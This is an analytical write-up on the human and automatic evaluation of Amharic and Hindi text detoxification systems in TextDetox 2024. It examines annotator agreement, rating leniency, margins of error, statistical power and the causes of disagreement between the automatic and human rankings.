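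These labels also affected the detoxification test, because Dementieva and colleagues took some of its Amharic sentences from tweets that this project had labelled offensive. They say that three native speakers did the labelling, but the 2022 paper describes three workers per tweet from a pool of hundreds, many of whom were suspected of not knowing Amharic. The lecturers who later reviewed the tweets probably removed many of the mistakes, but any that remained could explain some of the "none" votes on toxicity in 2024.

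A year later, *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches* (Ayele, Yimam and colleagues, 2023) used trained native speakers instead. Two annotators independently labelled each of about 15,100 tweets, and a third person decided the final label. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 in the trial and 0.48 in the main study. The paper calls the earlier Toloka data "low-quality".

| Amharic labels | Annotators | Per tweet | Coefficient |
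|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, offensive or normal (Ayele and colleagues, 2022) | 579 Toloka workers | 3 | Fleiss' κ 0.34 |
| Hate, offensive, normal or unsure (Ayele and colleagues, 2023) | Trained native speakers | 2 | Cohen's κ 0.48 |
| Hate, abuse or neutral (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | 11 people | 3 | Cohen's κ 0.60 |
| Sentiment (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | 3 people | 3 | Cohen's κ 0.54 |
| Emotion (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | 5 people | 5 | Cohen's κ 0.40 |

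The trained annotators agreed more than the crowd, but the two studies sampled different tweets and used different coefficients, so training may not explain the whole difference. Small teams can also reach much higher agreement on Amharic hate speech. The 2022 paper cites two earlier laboratory projects with kappas of 0.57 and 0.8. However, some of this higher agreement could be shared habit, because two people who train together may learn to make the same choices.

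The researchers knew who the trained annotators were, knew that they spoke Amharic, and discussed difficult cases with them. This set them apart from the Toloka workers more than pay or speed did, and those two factors don't explain much of the gap. In one Toloka batch, a page of 15 tweets took about five minutes and paid 10 cents, or roughly 21 seconds per tweet and $1.16 an hour. The trained annotators could label 150 tweets an hour, or one every 24 seconds, for about $1.50.

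Crowd workers also show low agreement in other languages. The 2022 paper cites kappas of 0.15 for English, 0.20 for Arabic and 0.24 for French from one crowdsourced hate-speech study, and 0.46 for English from another. Among African languages, *Beyond Majority Voting* lists hate-speech kappas of 0.36 for Somali, 0.55 for isiXhosa and 0.71 for Yorùbá. *AfriHate* (2025), which covers 15 African languages including Amharic, reports values from 0.46 to 0.81, but it uses Randolph's kappa, which can be much higher than Fleiss' kappa when some labels are much more common than others.

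All these annotators were labelling hate speech, where much of the difficulty lies in telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. The TextDetox raters only had to choose the more offensive of two texts. Agreement can depend heavily on the question asked. In *HateBR*, a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for whether a comment was offensive but 0.46 for how offensive it was. The toxicity votes in 2024 may therefore have been more consistent than the hate-speech figures suggest. There is no comparable Amharic study for the question about meaning.

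### Hindi has fewer studies to draw on

Hindi has no equivalent of the two Amharic studies. The toxic sentences come from HASOC, the 2019 collection of hostile posts, but Dementieva and colleagues do not report agreement among its annotators. A single researcher then decided which posts could be detoxified, so agreement on that decision cannot be measured. Mukherjee and colleagues had language experts rate Hindi rewrites but published no agreement coefficient either.

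The nearest figure is for Urdu, which is very close to Hindi in everyday speech but has a different script. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 among annotators who judged whether 3,197 Urdu tweets were hateful. They had standard guidelines and training in cultural context. This suggests that well-prepared annotators can agree closely in a language like Hindi, but it does not show that paid crowd workers did so in 2024.

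The Hindi ratings may be more reliable because Hindi has far more speakers than Amharic, which should make raters easier to find online. This is a guess, since nobody has published the number or location of the 2024 raters in either language.

### The high Amharic scores for meaning

The Amharic raters found that nearly every system preserved meaning. Twelve of the 18 systems scored at least 0.94 on human SIM, compared with two of the 18 in Hindi. The median score was 0.96 in Amharic and about 0.76 in Hindi. The Amharic scores show a ceiling effect, meaning that nearly all of them are so high that they hardly distinguish the systems.

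Most of the high scores are easy to explain. Nine of the 12 systems had an automatic SIM of at least 0.83, so their outputs stayed close to the original tweets. The remaining three, Yekaterina29, nlp_enjoyers and gleb.shnshn, are more surprising:

| Amharic system | Automatic SIM | Human SIM | Human FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| gleb.shnshn | 0.725 | 0.960 | 0.610 |
| Human references | 0.683 | 0.990 | 0.920 |
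| nlp_enjoyers | 0.640 | 0.940 | 0.860 |
| Yekaterina29 | 0.589 | 0.980 | 0.690 |
| SINAI | 0.588 | 0.520 | 0.360 |
| Team Iron Autobots | 0.355 | 0.250 | 0.310 |

One explanation is that these systems preserved the meaning and the embedding model scored it too low. The human references are good evidence for this. Their automatic SIM is only 0.683, the lowest for references in any of the nine languages, although a lecturer wrote each one to keep the message and experts checked the pairs. Dementieva also writes that embedding models still perform poorly on Amharic. The raters also rejected bad outputs. They accepted only about half of SINAI's, although its automatic SIM was almost the same as Yekaterina29's.

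The other explanation is that the Amharic raters applied a low standard. The same systems' lower scores in other languages support this. Yekaterina29, which fine-tuned one type of model on the small set of example pairs for each language, had a human SIM between 0.71 and 0.85 in the other eight languages and 0.98 in Amharic. gleb.shnshn, which prompted LLaMa-3 without examples, scored between 0.50 and 0.77 elsewhere and 0.96 in Amharic. nlp_enjoyers scored between 0.43 and 0.80 elsewhere and 0.94 in Amharic.

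Raters gave all three systems their highest scores for preserving meaning in Amharic, which is odd for a language with little training data. They also found 31% of Yekaterina29's Amharic outputs and 39% of gleb.shnshn's less fluent than the originals. A weak embedding model can explain the low automatic scores, but not why human raters scored Amharic so much higher than the other languages. Lenient rating therefore probably accounts for part of the result, even though the raters noticed the worst failures. The comparison is limited because both the toxic sentences and the raters differ between languages.

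The scoring method may have raised the scores further. If the organisers judged each rewrite by majority vote, as the published scores suggest, it needed only two "yes" votes out of three. If each rater independently says "yes" with probability q, the chance of a majority is q²(3 − 2q). Raters who say "yes" 80% of the time would then produce an average score of about 0.90, and 92% would produce about 0.98.

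Protasov and colleagues compared three embedding-based measures with the raters' answers about meaning. In both Amharic and Hindi, similarity to the toxic original matched those answers best, ahead of the measure that used only the human reference and the one that used both texts. They worry that raters may favour outputs that stay close to the source and mark down good paraphrases with different wording. Such a bias may have helped the nine systems whose outputs were close to the original, but it can't explain Yekaterina29's high score.

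Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by adding two checks to the rating task. First, they could mix in rewrites whose meaning they have deliberately changed, for instance by adding a "not" or naming a different person. If the raters accept many of these, their standard is too low. Second, they could ask independent Amharic speakers to write down what each of Yekaterina29's rewrites says before seeing the original. If those accounts match the originals, the raters were right and the embedding model was wrong.

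### Disagreement as error or as information

Most projects treat disagreement as a fault in the data. For an emotion dataset in Ethiopian languages, *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) had new annotators redo the disputed items and excluded those on which people still disagreed. This approach makes sense because some disagreement comes from error. Some of the Toloka workers in 2022 apparently couldn't read Amharic, so their votes aren't evidence of how Amharic speakers see a tweet. Competent raters also make chance errors, as when the Chinese raters in 2024 gave nearly identical sentences different fluency ratings.

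Competent people can also disagree about what a text means or whom it insults. In the 2023 study, a lawyer, a political scientist and a journalism scholar discussed why annotators had chosen different labels. In one tweet, a user explained that the word "Medede" means a crazy, naughty and disrespectful person. Both annotators thought the tweet insulted another user and labelled it offensive, but the person who decided the final label read it as a definition and labelled it normal. In the 2022 data, a line about scattered flour returning as a storm makes sense only to readers who know that it referred to rebel forces capturing territory after the government had declared them destroyed.

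In Ethiopia, such readings could easily depend on politics and ethnicity. *AfriHate* reports 1,247 Amharic labels for hatred with a political target, 902 for hatred with an ethnic target and only 15 for hatred concerning gender. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) recruited 11 Amharic speakers of varied ethnic, religious and social backgrounds and had five of them label each tweet. All five agreed on only 39% of about 8,300 tweets. They agreed on 49% of normal tweets and 31% of offensive ones.

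Full agreement among five annotators on only 39% of tweets is compatible with fairly high agreement between any two. If each annotator independently chose the most common label 83% of the time, all five would choose it on about 39% of tweets, and a group of three would on about 57%. The 39% figure also doesn't show that the annotators' backgrounds caused their disagreements, since carelessness would have the same effect. Ayele and colleagues don't compare annotators from different ethnic or regional groups in their 2022 and 2023 accounts of agreement.

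For Hindi, differences of region, dialect, religion or caste could matter in the same way, but none of the Hindi evaluations discussed here breaks down its ratings by these groups. The organisers excluded sentences that expressed direct hatred of groups, which should reduce the problem in both languages. The remaining sentences mostly contain swearing and personal insults, and political loyalties probably have less influence on how raters judge these.

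If some of the disagreement comes from differences between groups, a majority vote can hide it. Suppose 20% of raters belong to a community that always finds a certain word offensive, and the other 80% never do. If three raters are chosen at random, at least two will come from the smaller group only about 10% of the time, so the vote roughly halves that group's influence. A plain average would preserve the 20%, and the TextDetox organisers seem to have used one for toxicity, where such differences are most likely. Tie-breaking rules can also favour one side. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* resolved two-against-two ties by giving priority to "hate", then to "offensive".

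*Beyond Majority Voting* proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree and modelling each group's view separately. This can help distinguish error from opinion, because random mistakes are scattered, whereas people who share a view tend to disagree repeatedly with the same colleagues. Finding such patterns requires many judgements from each person. The trained annotators of 2023 each labelled between 3,800 and 4,500 tweets, which is enough. In one of the 2022 Toloka batches, the average worker labelled about 38, so few pairs of workers would have had enough tweets in common to compare.

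## How far can a ranking from 100 sentences be trusted?

Raters judged only 100 of the 600 test sentences in each language. Even if they had agreed perfectly, a different 100 sentences would have produced different scores and perhaps a different ranking of the systems. Dementieva and colleagues report the scores to three decimals without error margins or significance tests, but readers can estimate rough margins from the averages.

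### The margin of error of one score

Human SIM is the share of a system's 100 rewrites that keep the meaning. If the system's true rate is p and the n sentences are a random sample, this share varies from sample to sample. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 0.90 measured on 100 sentences, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a published score of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Halving the standard error requires four times as many sentences.

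Here n is the number of sentences. Each sentence has three raters, but people who judge the same rewrite mostly react to the same words, so their votes are not independent. Using all 300 votes as n would understate the error, giving 0.017.

The formula also doesn't work for perfect scores. Three Amharic systems have a human SIM of 1.000, which gives a standard error of zero. Yet a system that loses the meaning of 3% of all sentences has about a 5% chance of preserving the meaning of every sentence in a sample of 100.

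### The margin of error of human J

Human J is the product of three averages, and the relative errors of the factors combine like this:

SE(J) / J ≈ √[(SE(STA) / STA)² + (SE(SIM) / SIM)² + (SE(FL) / FL)²]

SomethingAwful, a fine-tuned multilingual model in second place in Amharic, scored 0.801 for STA, 0.980 for SIM and 0.910 for FL, so its J is 0.714. The standard errors for SIM and FL are 0.014 and 0.029. The error for STA depends on how the toxicity scores varied between sentences, which the average does not show. Three assumptions give three margins:

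| Assumed toxicity scores of single sentences | SE of STA | 95% margin for J |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 or 1 | 0.040 | ±0.085 |
| All 0.5 or 1 | 0.024 | ±0.065 |
| Nearly the same for every sentence | 0.007 | ±0.050 |

The first row is a worst case, in which raters found a fifth of the rewrites more offensive than the originals. The last row is a best case that would require split votes on nearly every sentence. A cautious estimate of the margin is ±0.065 to ±0.085. Even the narrower margin puts SomethingAwful's J between about 0.65 and 0.78, a range that includes the scores of all seven leading Amharic systems.

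These margins hold only if the errors in the three criteria are unrelated. If the rewrites that lose the meaning also tend to be the garbled ones, the true margin is wider. If the rewrites that remove toxicity most thoroughly tend to lose meaning, the errors partly cancel and the true margin is narrower. The margins also don't account for differences in raters' standards, such as when an unusually lenient group judges one system.

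The scores of the top ten Amharic systems range from 0.724 to 0.610, a spread of 0.114. Ten equally good systems would also get different scores by chance. If their errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average. The standard errors of the top ten systems average between 0.032 and 0.045, depending on the toxicity votes, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.10 to 0.14. The published spread is therefore no larger than expected from ten equally good systems.

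### Comparing systems on the same sentences

The errors are not fully independent, however, because every system rewrote the same 100 sentences. If the sample happened to contain many easy tweets, all the scores would rise together and the differences would change little. For two systems with the same standard error, the error of their difference is

SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0, the difference is 1.41 times as uncertain as a single score. With r = 0.5 it is exactly as uncertain, and with r = 0.8 only 0.63 times. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of translation ratings, likewise found that rating the same items for every system makes comparisons more accurate.

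For yes-or-no scores, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which ignores sentences on which both systems pass or both fail and counts only those on which one passes and the other fails. The Amharic table allows one such test without the individual ratings, because team SmurfCat preserved the meaning of all 100 sentences and ZhongyuLuo of 89. SmurfCat alone therefore succeeded on 11 sentences, and ZhongyuLuo alone on none. If the systems were equally good, each of the 11 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all 11 favouring the same system would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.

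SmurfCat is clearly better at preserving meaning by these raters' standards, but the two systems' J scores differ by only 0.010 because ZhongyuLuo has a higher human STA (0.875 against 0.768). Two systems with nearly equal J scores can therefore have different strengths.

J needs a randomisation test because it is not a yes-or-no score. The analyst tosses a coin for each sentence to decide whether to swap the two systems' ratings, then recalculates both J scores and their difference. After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the real one. The test requires each sentence's scores. Protasov and colleagues link to public collections of the toxicity and meaning judgements, which would supply two of the three criteria.

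### Two systems that look almost the same

The results tables contain a natural experiment on how much human scores can move. Team nlp_enjoyers used the same recipe as the organisers' mT5 baseline, fine-tuning the same model on the same example pairs. In eight of the nine languages, their automatic STA, SIM and ChrF never differ by more than 0.007, and in English all three are identical. The human scores are much further apart:

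| Language | Human SIM, mT5 | Human SIM, nlp_enjoyers | Human J, mT5 | Human J, nlp_enjoyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.677 | 0.669 |
| Spanish | 0.630 | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.423 |
| German | 0.750 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.545 |
| Arabic | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.626 | 0.557 |
| Hindi | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.601 | 0.666 |
| Ukrainian | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| Russian | 0.440 | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.501 |
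| Amharic | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.607 | 0.697 |

The two systems' J scores differ by 0.060 on average, and each system leads in four languages. The gap is 0.090 in Amharic, between fourth and eleventh place, and 0.065 in Hindi, between eighth and twelfth.

The difference in scores can be attributed to the raters only if the two systems produced the same text. They may have, since the organisers' model is available for download as TextDetox's *mT5-XL Detoxification Baseline*, and two separately trained models would be unlikely to match this closely in eight languages. However, the automatic STA for Chinese is 0.289 for the baseline and 0.375 for nlp_enjoyers, so at least some of the Chinese outputs must differ. Two systems can also have equal averages while succeeding on different sentences.

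The gaps are puzzlingly large if the texts are the same, because two ratings of identical text should be closer together than ratings of two separate samples. For human SIM, separate samples of 100 sentences would produce a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 0.063 across these eight languages, but the actual gap is 0.085. Either the raters' standards shifted considerably between the two sets of ratings, or the outputs differ more than their average automatic scores suggest. Comparing the released outputs line by line would show which. Until someone does that, the gap is not evidence that the raters are unreliable.

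By contrast, a second pair of nearly identical systems received similar human scores. For English text, the Backtranslation baseline needs no translation and just runs a public English detoxification model. ZhongyuLuo used the same model, and the two have identical automatic scores. Raters gave both 0.820 for SIM and 0.940 for FL, with STA scores of 0.941 and 0.953, resulting in J scores of 0.725 and 0.734. Either the English raters were very consistent or the organisers reused ratings for identical texts. In either case, we learn little about raters of Amharic.

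### Statistical power

Before collecting ratings, researchers need to know their study's statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. The conventional minimum is 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one system to another. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 people would find one only about 30% of the time.

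For two pass rates p₁ and p₂ measured on independent samples, the number of sentences needed per system is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a score of 0.90 from 0.80 takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 sentences, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. With only 100 sentences, power is about 52%, so the study would miss a real difference of ten points nearly half the time. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 680 sentences, more than the whole test set for a language.

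Pairing can considerably reduce the number of sentences needed. In the ten-point example, two systems that fail independently would get different verdicts on 26% of the sentences. If they mostly fail on the same sentences and get different verdicts on only 14%, about 100 sentences are enough.

Pairing could not realistically make 100 sentences enough to establish which system is first in Amharic. ZhongyuLuo leads SomethingAwful by 0.010. If that were the true difference, detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 19,000 to 29,000 sentences per system on independent samples, and around 10,000 on paired samples if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

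Low power also distorts the differences that a study does find. In the example of 0.90 and 0.80, a sample of 100 yields a significant result only when the observed gap is at least about 0.098. The gaps that reach significance therefore average about 0.14, although the true gap is 0.10. Card and colleagues warn that underpowered studies can even show an effect in the wrong direction. They also advise against calculating a study's power from its observed difference, because that difference may be inflated.

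### Samples of 100 in other evaluations

The TextDetox sample is typical of the field in size. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major language-technology conference, and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a median of 100 items and reports that only 23% of papers on text generation included any analysis of statistical significance.

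Card and colleagues then simulated typical studies, using several large collections of ratings to estimate how much raters and items vary. The most common design, with 100 items and three raters each, had adequate power to detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even under their more favourable assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item. These figures are only a rough guide to human J, because they are for graded ratings and human J is a product of three scores. In Amharic, a threshold of 0.2 would separate ZhongyuLuo from only the bottom four of the other 17 systems.

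Studies of automatic summarisation found similar results. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference summary's words that a system reproduces. When systems were one or two points apart, human evaluation had a statistical power of about 0.20 with 100 samples and about 0.50 with 500. With 50 to 100 samples, power reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart.

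The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) kept the design at 100 documents with three judgements per summary and varied only the number of raters. Statistical power dropped sharply when there were few raters, because each person's habits then affected more of the results. The Amharic and Hindi ratings also had three judgements on each of 100 items, but the number of raters is unknown.

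Better raters would help only up to a point. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) finds that even a hypothetical annotator who makes no mistakes performs poorly with few judgements. Some sentences are harder than others, so a small sample may favour one system by chance.

### How stable is a whole ranking?

Power concerns one pair of systems at a time. To judge an entire ranking, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is calculated by taking the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing the result by the total number of pairs. With 18 systems there are 153 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means the two rankings disagree on seven or eight of them.

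Smaller studies can be simulated from a large one. *Experts, Errors, and Context* did this with professional translators' ratings to find how many ratings per system were needed to reach a tau of 0.9 with the full results. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a more recent translation study, ranks systems on random subsets containing 10% to 90% of its data and averages the tau over 100 runs. Both methods somewhat overestimate the reliability of small studies because they reuse ratings from the large one. If the original raters were too lenient towards a system, every subset will tend to repeat that error.

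A stricter check is to compare separate raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators rate each translation. When two of them ranked 13 English-to-Chinese systems on a single document, the tau between their rankings averaged 0.29. Over all the documents both had rated (about 90, with some 1,000 segments), it rose to 0.85. Averaging over more documents clearly helps, but a tau of 0.85 still means disagreement on about six of the 78 pairs of systems, and these were professionals rating roughly ten times as many items as the TextDetox raters did. For 15 English-to-German systems, the corresponding tau was 0.69.

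A high tau can also come mostly from pairs of systems that are easy to rank. In Amharic, SINAI and Team Iron Autobots scored 0.145 and 0.065, far below the other 16 systems. If a second study kept those two in the same order at the bottom and ranked the other 16 at random, the expected tau would still be about 0.22. Riley and colleagues therefore prefer stable ranking probability, the chance that every significant difference found in one study points in the same direction when the study is repeated. A single reversal counts as a failure, but a swap between two systems with no significant difference in the first study does not.

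They strongly recommend giving the same rater every system's output for a given input. A strict rater then lowers every system's score on that input, not just one. Dementieva and colleagues do not report whether Toloka assigned the work this way. If it did not, differences between raters could cancel some of the benefit of using the same sentences.

### Bootstrap intervals

With scores for single sentences, the bootstrap can estimate the spread of the toxicity votes and the correlation between criteria from the data, so neither has to be guessed. A computer draws 100 sentences at random from the original 100, putting each one back after it is drawn, so some appear more than once and about 37 not at all. It calculates J for every system on that draw, then repeats both steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of a system's J scores form its interval.

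Using the same draw for all systems preserves the advantage of pairing. The analyst can record the difference between two systems in each draw, and if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the gap is significant at roughly the 5% level. The draws also give each system a range of ranks, such as first to ninth in 95% of draws, which is more informative than a single rank.

The bootstrap cannot produce failures that the sample does not contain. The three Amharic systems with a human SIM of 1.000 would score 1.000 in every draw, so their intervals would be too narrow. Resampling sentences also treats the raters as fixed. To account for chance in which raters voted, the analyst has to resample raters too, which requires knowing who gave each vote.

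### From places to tiers

Testing all 153 pairs of systems at a 5% threshold would produce seven or eight false differences on average if the systems were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 153, or about 0.0003. Holm's method is less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05 / 152 to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false difference to 5%, but they also reduce statistical power, which is already low with 100 sentences.

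Someone who only wants to know which systems might be the best can compare just the leader with the 17 others, which loosens the Bonferroni threshold to 0.05 / 17, or about 0.003. The systems that are not significantly worse than the leader then form the top tier. The published averages allow a rough version of this calculation if the samples are treated as independent. The ranges below reflect two assumptions about the toxicity votes, one that every sentence scored either 0.5 or 1, and the other that every sentence scored either 0 or 1.

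| | Amharic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system | ZhongyuLuo | VitalyProtasov |
| Human J of the leader | 0.724 | 0.873 |
| 95% margin | ±0.07 to ±0.08 | ±0.06 |
| Systems in the top tier, no correction | 7 to 12 | 3 or 4 |
| Systems in the top tier, Bonferroni correction | 12 to 14 | 5 or 6 |

The Hindi ratings separate the top systems from the rest much more clearly than the Amharic ratings do. In Hindi, VitalyProtasov, SomethingAwful and nikita.sushko are ahead of most other systems, though the order of these three is uncertain. In Amharic, the corrected top tier contains at least two-thirds of the systems, including the Delete baseline. A paired analysis might shrink these tiers, and accounting for differences between raters might enlarge them.

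Systems share a tier when the study failed to separate them from the tier's leader. This often happens with a small sample, even when the systems are not equally good. Lower tiers are also somewhat arbitrary. The usual procedure starts each new tier with the best remaining system, so two systems with nearly the same score can end up in different tiers. A fairer presentation gives each system a range of places. If three of the 18 systems are significantly better than a given system and five are significantly worse, it belongs somewhere between fourth and thirteenth place.

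## Where do automatic and human rankings differ, and why?

The automatic and human overall leaderboards of TextDetox 2024 are similar, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.89 across the 18 systems that entered every language. Team SmurfCat came first on automatic J, averaged over the nine languages, and second with the raters, while SomethingAwful rose from sixth to first. The runner-up on automatic J, lmeribal, was never rated, and its scores in all nine languages match those that Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) report in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* for an earlier version of SmurfCat's model. Without lmeribal, SomethingAwful was fifth on automatic J, and the top five are the same systems as the raters' top five, in a different order.

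The agreement is much weaker within single languages. These coefficients are calculated from the tables in the overview by Dementieva and colleagues, for the same 18 systems each time:

| Language | ρ between automatic J and human J |
|---|---|
| German | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.78 |
| Ukrainian | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 0.25 |
| English | 0.05 |

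Averaging over nine languages evens out both the raters' random errors and the metrics' language-specific errors, but this doesn't help someone choosing a system for Amharic alone.

English has the most training data but the lowest coefficient in the table, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the order. Team cake, which prompted the Chinese chatbot Kimi with examples, ranked 17th of the 18 English systems on automatic J but first with the human raters. Part of the English result is noise, because 17 of the 18 systems have a human J between 0.67 and 0.91, and 100 sentences are too few to rank such close scores reliably. The coefficients are also imprecise. With 18 systems, a ρ of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the gap between Amharic and Hindi could easily be chance.

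The automatic scores cover all 600 test sentences, but the human scores cover only a random sample of 100. Some systems will have done better or worse on that sample than they would have on the full set, which lowers the correlations a little. Several of the disagreements below are far too large to come from sampling. Recomputing the automatic scores on the same 100 sentences would show how much of the disagreement does.

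### The rankings in Amharic and Hindi

Ranks in both tables are among the 18 systems, without the human references.

| Amharic | Automatic J | Rank | Human J | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZhongyuLuo | 0.095 | 16 | 0.724 | 1 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.299 | 4 | 0.714 | 2 |
| SmurfCat | 0.378 | 1 | 0.714 | 3 |
| nlp_enjoyers | 0.157 | 11 (tied) | 0.697 | 4 |
| nikita.sushko | 0.328 | 2 | 0.680 | 6 |
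| VitalyProtasov | 0.310 | 3 | 0.680 | 7 |
| Delete | 0.269 | 7 | 0.628 | 8 |
| mkrisnai | 0.205 | 8 | 0.489 | 15 |
| Human references | 0.601 | – | 0.851 | – |

| Hindi | Automatic J | Rank | Human J | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalyProtasov | 0.320 | 2 | 0.873 | 1 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.269 | 3 | 0.862 | 2 |
| nikita.sushko | 0.240 | 5 | 0.840 | 3 |
| SmurfCat | 0.355 | 1 | 0.682 | 7 |
| Delete | 0.104 | 17 | 0.653 | 10 |
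| gleb.shnshn | 0.244 | 4 | 0.646 | 11 |
| SINAI | 0.224 | 6 | 0.541 | 14 |
| Human references | 0.298 | – | 0.965 | – |

In Amharic, much of the disagreement comes from one system, ZhongyuLuo, and ρ rises from 0.56 to 0.78 without it. In Hindi, the disagreement is spread across more systems, with SINAI, gleb.shnshn, Delete and SmurfCat each moving six to eight places between the two rankings.

### ZhongyuLuo in Amharic

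Luo, Luo and Wang (2024), in *Multilingual Text Detoxification Using Google Cloud Translation and Post-Processing*, describe how this entry works. It translates the tweet into English, detoxifies the English with a public model, translates the result back, and then removes or replaces any words that appear in the list of toxic Amharic words. The organisers' Backtranslation baseline does the same except for the last step, and it translates with a small version of NLLB. (The overview says that ZhongyuLuo used NLLB too, but the team's own paper names Google's service throughout.)

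The automatic scores can barely distinguish the two:

| Amharic | Classifier STA | Embedding SIM | ChrF | Automatic J | Raters' SIM | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZhongyuLuo | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.165 | 0.095 | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| Backtranslation | 0.819 | 0.618 | 0.135 | 0.075 | 0.690 | 0.543 |

Raters found that ZhongyuLuo kept the meaning of 89 sentences, while Backtranslation kept the meaning of 69. This gap is about 3.6 standard errors even if the samples are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely cause is ZhongyuLuo's better translator. An evaluation should detect that kind of improvement, but automatic J rose by only 0.02.

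ZhongyuLuo's low automatic rank comes mostly from ChrF, which measures overlap with the references. It ranked joint fourth on the classifier's score for toxicity removal and 12th on embedding similarity, but its ChrF was the third lowest. With SomethingAwful's ChrF of 0.438, its automatic J would have been about 0.24, enough for eighth place. Most of the remaining gap comes from the embedding score. With SomethingAwful's embedding score as well, its J would have been about 0.31, and it would have competed for third place.

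Its first place with the raters is far from certain, given the margins of error on 100 sentences. Even at the bottom of its margin, with a human J of about 0.64, it would rank seventh, well above 16th.

The same method failed in other languages, where the automatic and human evaluations agree. In German, its output evidently had little to do with the input, since the embedding similarity was 0.222 and raters judged that only one sentence in 100 kept its meaning. In Hindi, it ranked 16th in both evaluations. Luo and colleagues mark their Hindi output as incorrect and say it still contained offensive terms.

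### SmurfCat and the Hindi references

Hindi is the only language in which any system beat the human references on automatic J. SmurfCat scored 0.355 and VitalyProtasov 0.320, compared with 0.298 for the references. Human raters instead ranked the references well above SmurfCat, with scores of 0.965 and 0.682.

| Hindi | Classifier STA | Raters' STA | Embedding SIM | Raters' SIM | ChrF | Raters' FL |
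|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.367 | 0.975 | 0.814 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmurfCat | 0.634 | 0.961 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.631 | 1.000 |

The references have a large advantage because ChrF compares them with themselves, which gives them a perfect score. They still lost in the automatic ranking because the classifier labelled most of them toxic. If the raters' toxicity scores replaced the classifier's, the references would have a J of about 0.79 and SmurfCat about 0.48.

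The classifier explains only part of the difference. SmurfCat's main weakness in Hindi was losing meaning, which raters thought it did in 29 of the 100 sentences. Its embedding similarity score was only 0.015 below that of the references, so automatic J could barely reflect this weakness.

The two evaluations also give the criteria different weights in practice. In a product, the factor that varies most between systems has the most influence on the ranking. Dividing the highest score by the lowest gives a rough measure of this:

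| | Toxicity | Meaning | ChrF or fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, automatic | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Hindi, raters | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Amharic, automatic | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Amharic, raters | 1.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

In Hindi, therefore, the automatic ranking depends largely on toxicity, while the raters' ranking depends largely on meaning. In Amharic, ChrF has the most influence on the automatic ranking. The raters' large ratios for Amharic come from SINAI and Team Iron Autobots, which are far below the other systems. Without those two, the ratios for meaning and fluency fall to 1.4 and 1.6, and no criterion dominates.

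### What the toxicity classifier got wrong

The classifier did well on Hindi in its developers' test, but it gave the Hindi references a score of only 0.367, while human raters gave them 0.975. According to TextDetox's documentation page, *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages (2024)*, the developers held back a fifth of the labelled texts for testing, then trained the final version on all of them. The F1 score on that test (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.936 in Hindi, 0.778 in Amharic and 0.73 in Chinese.

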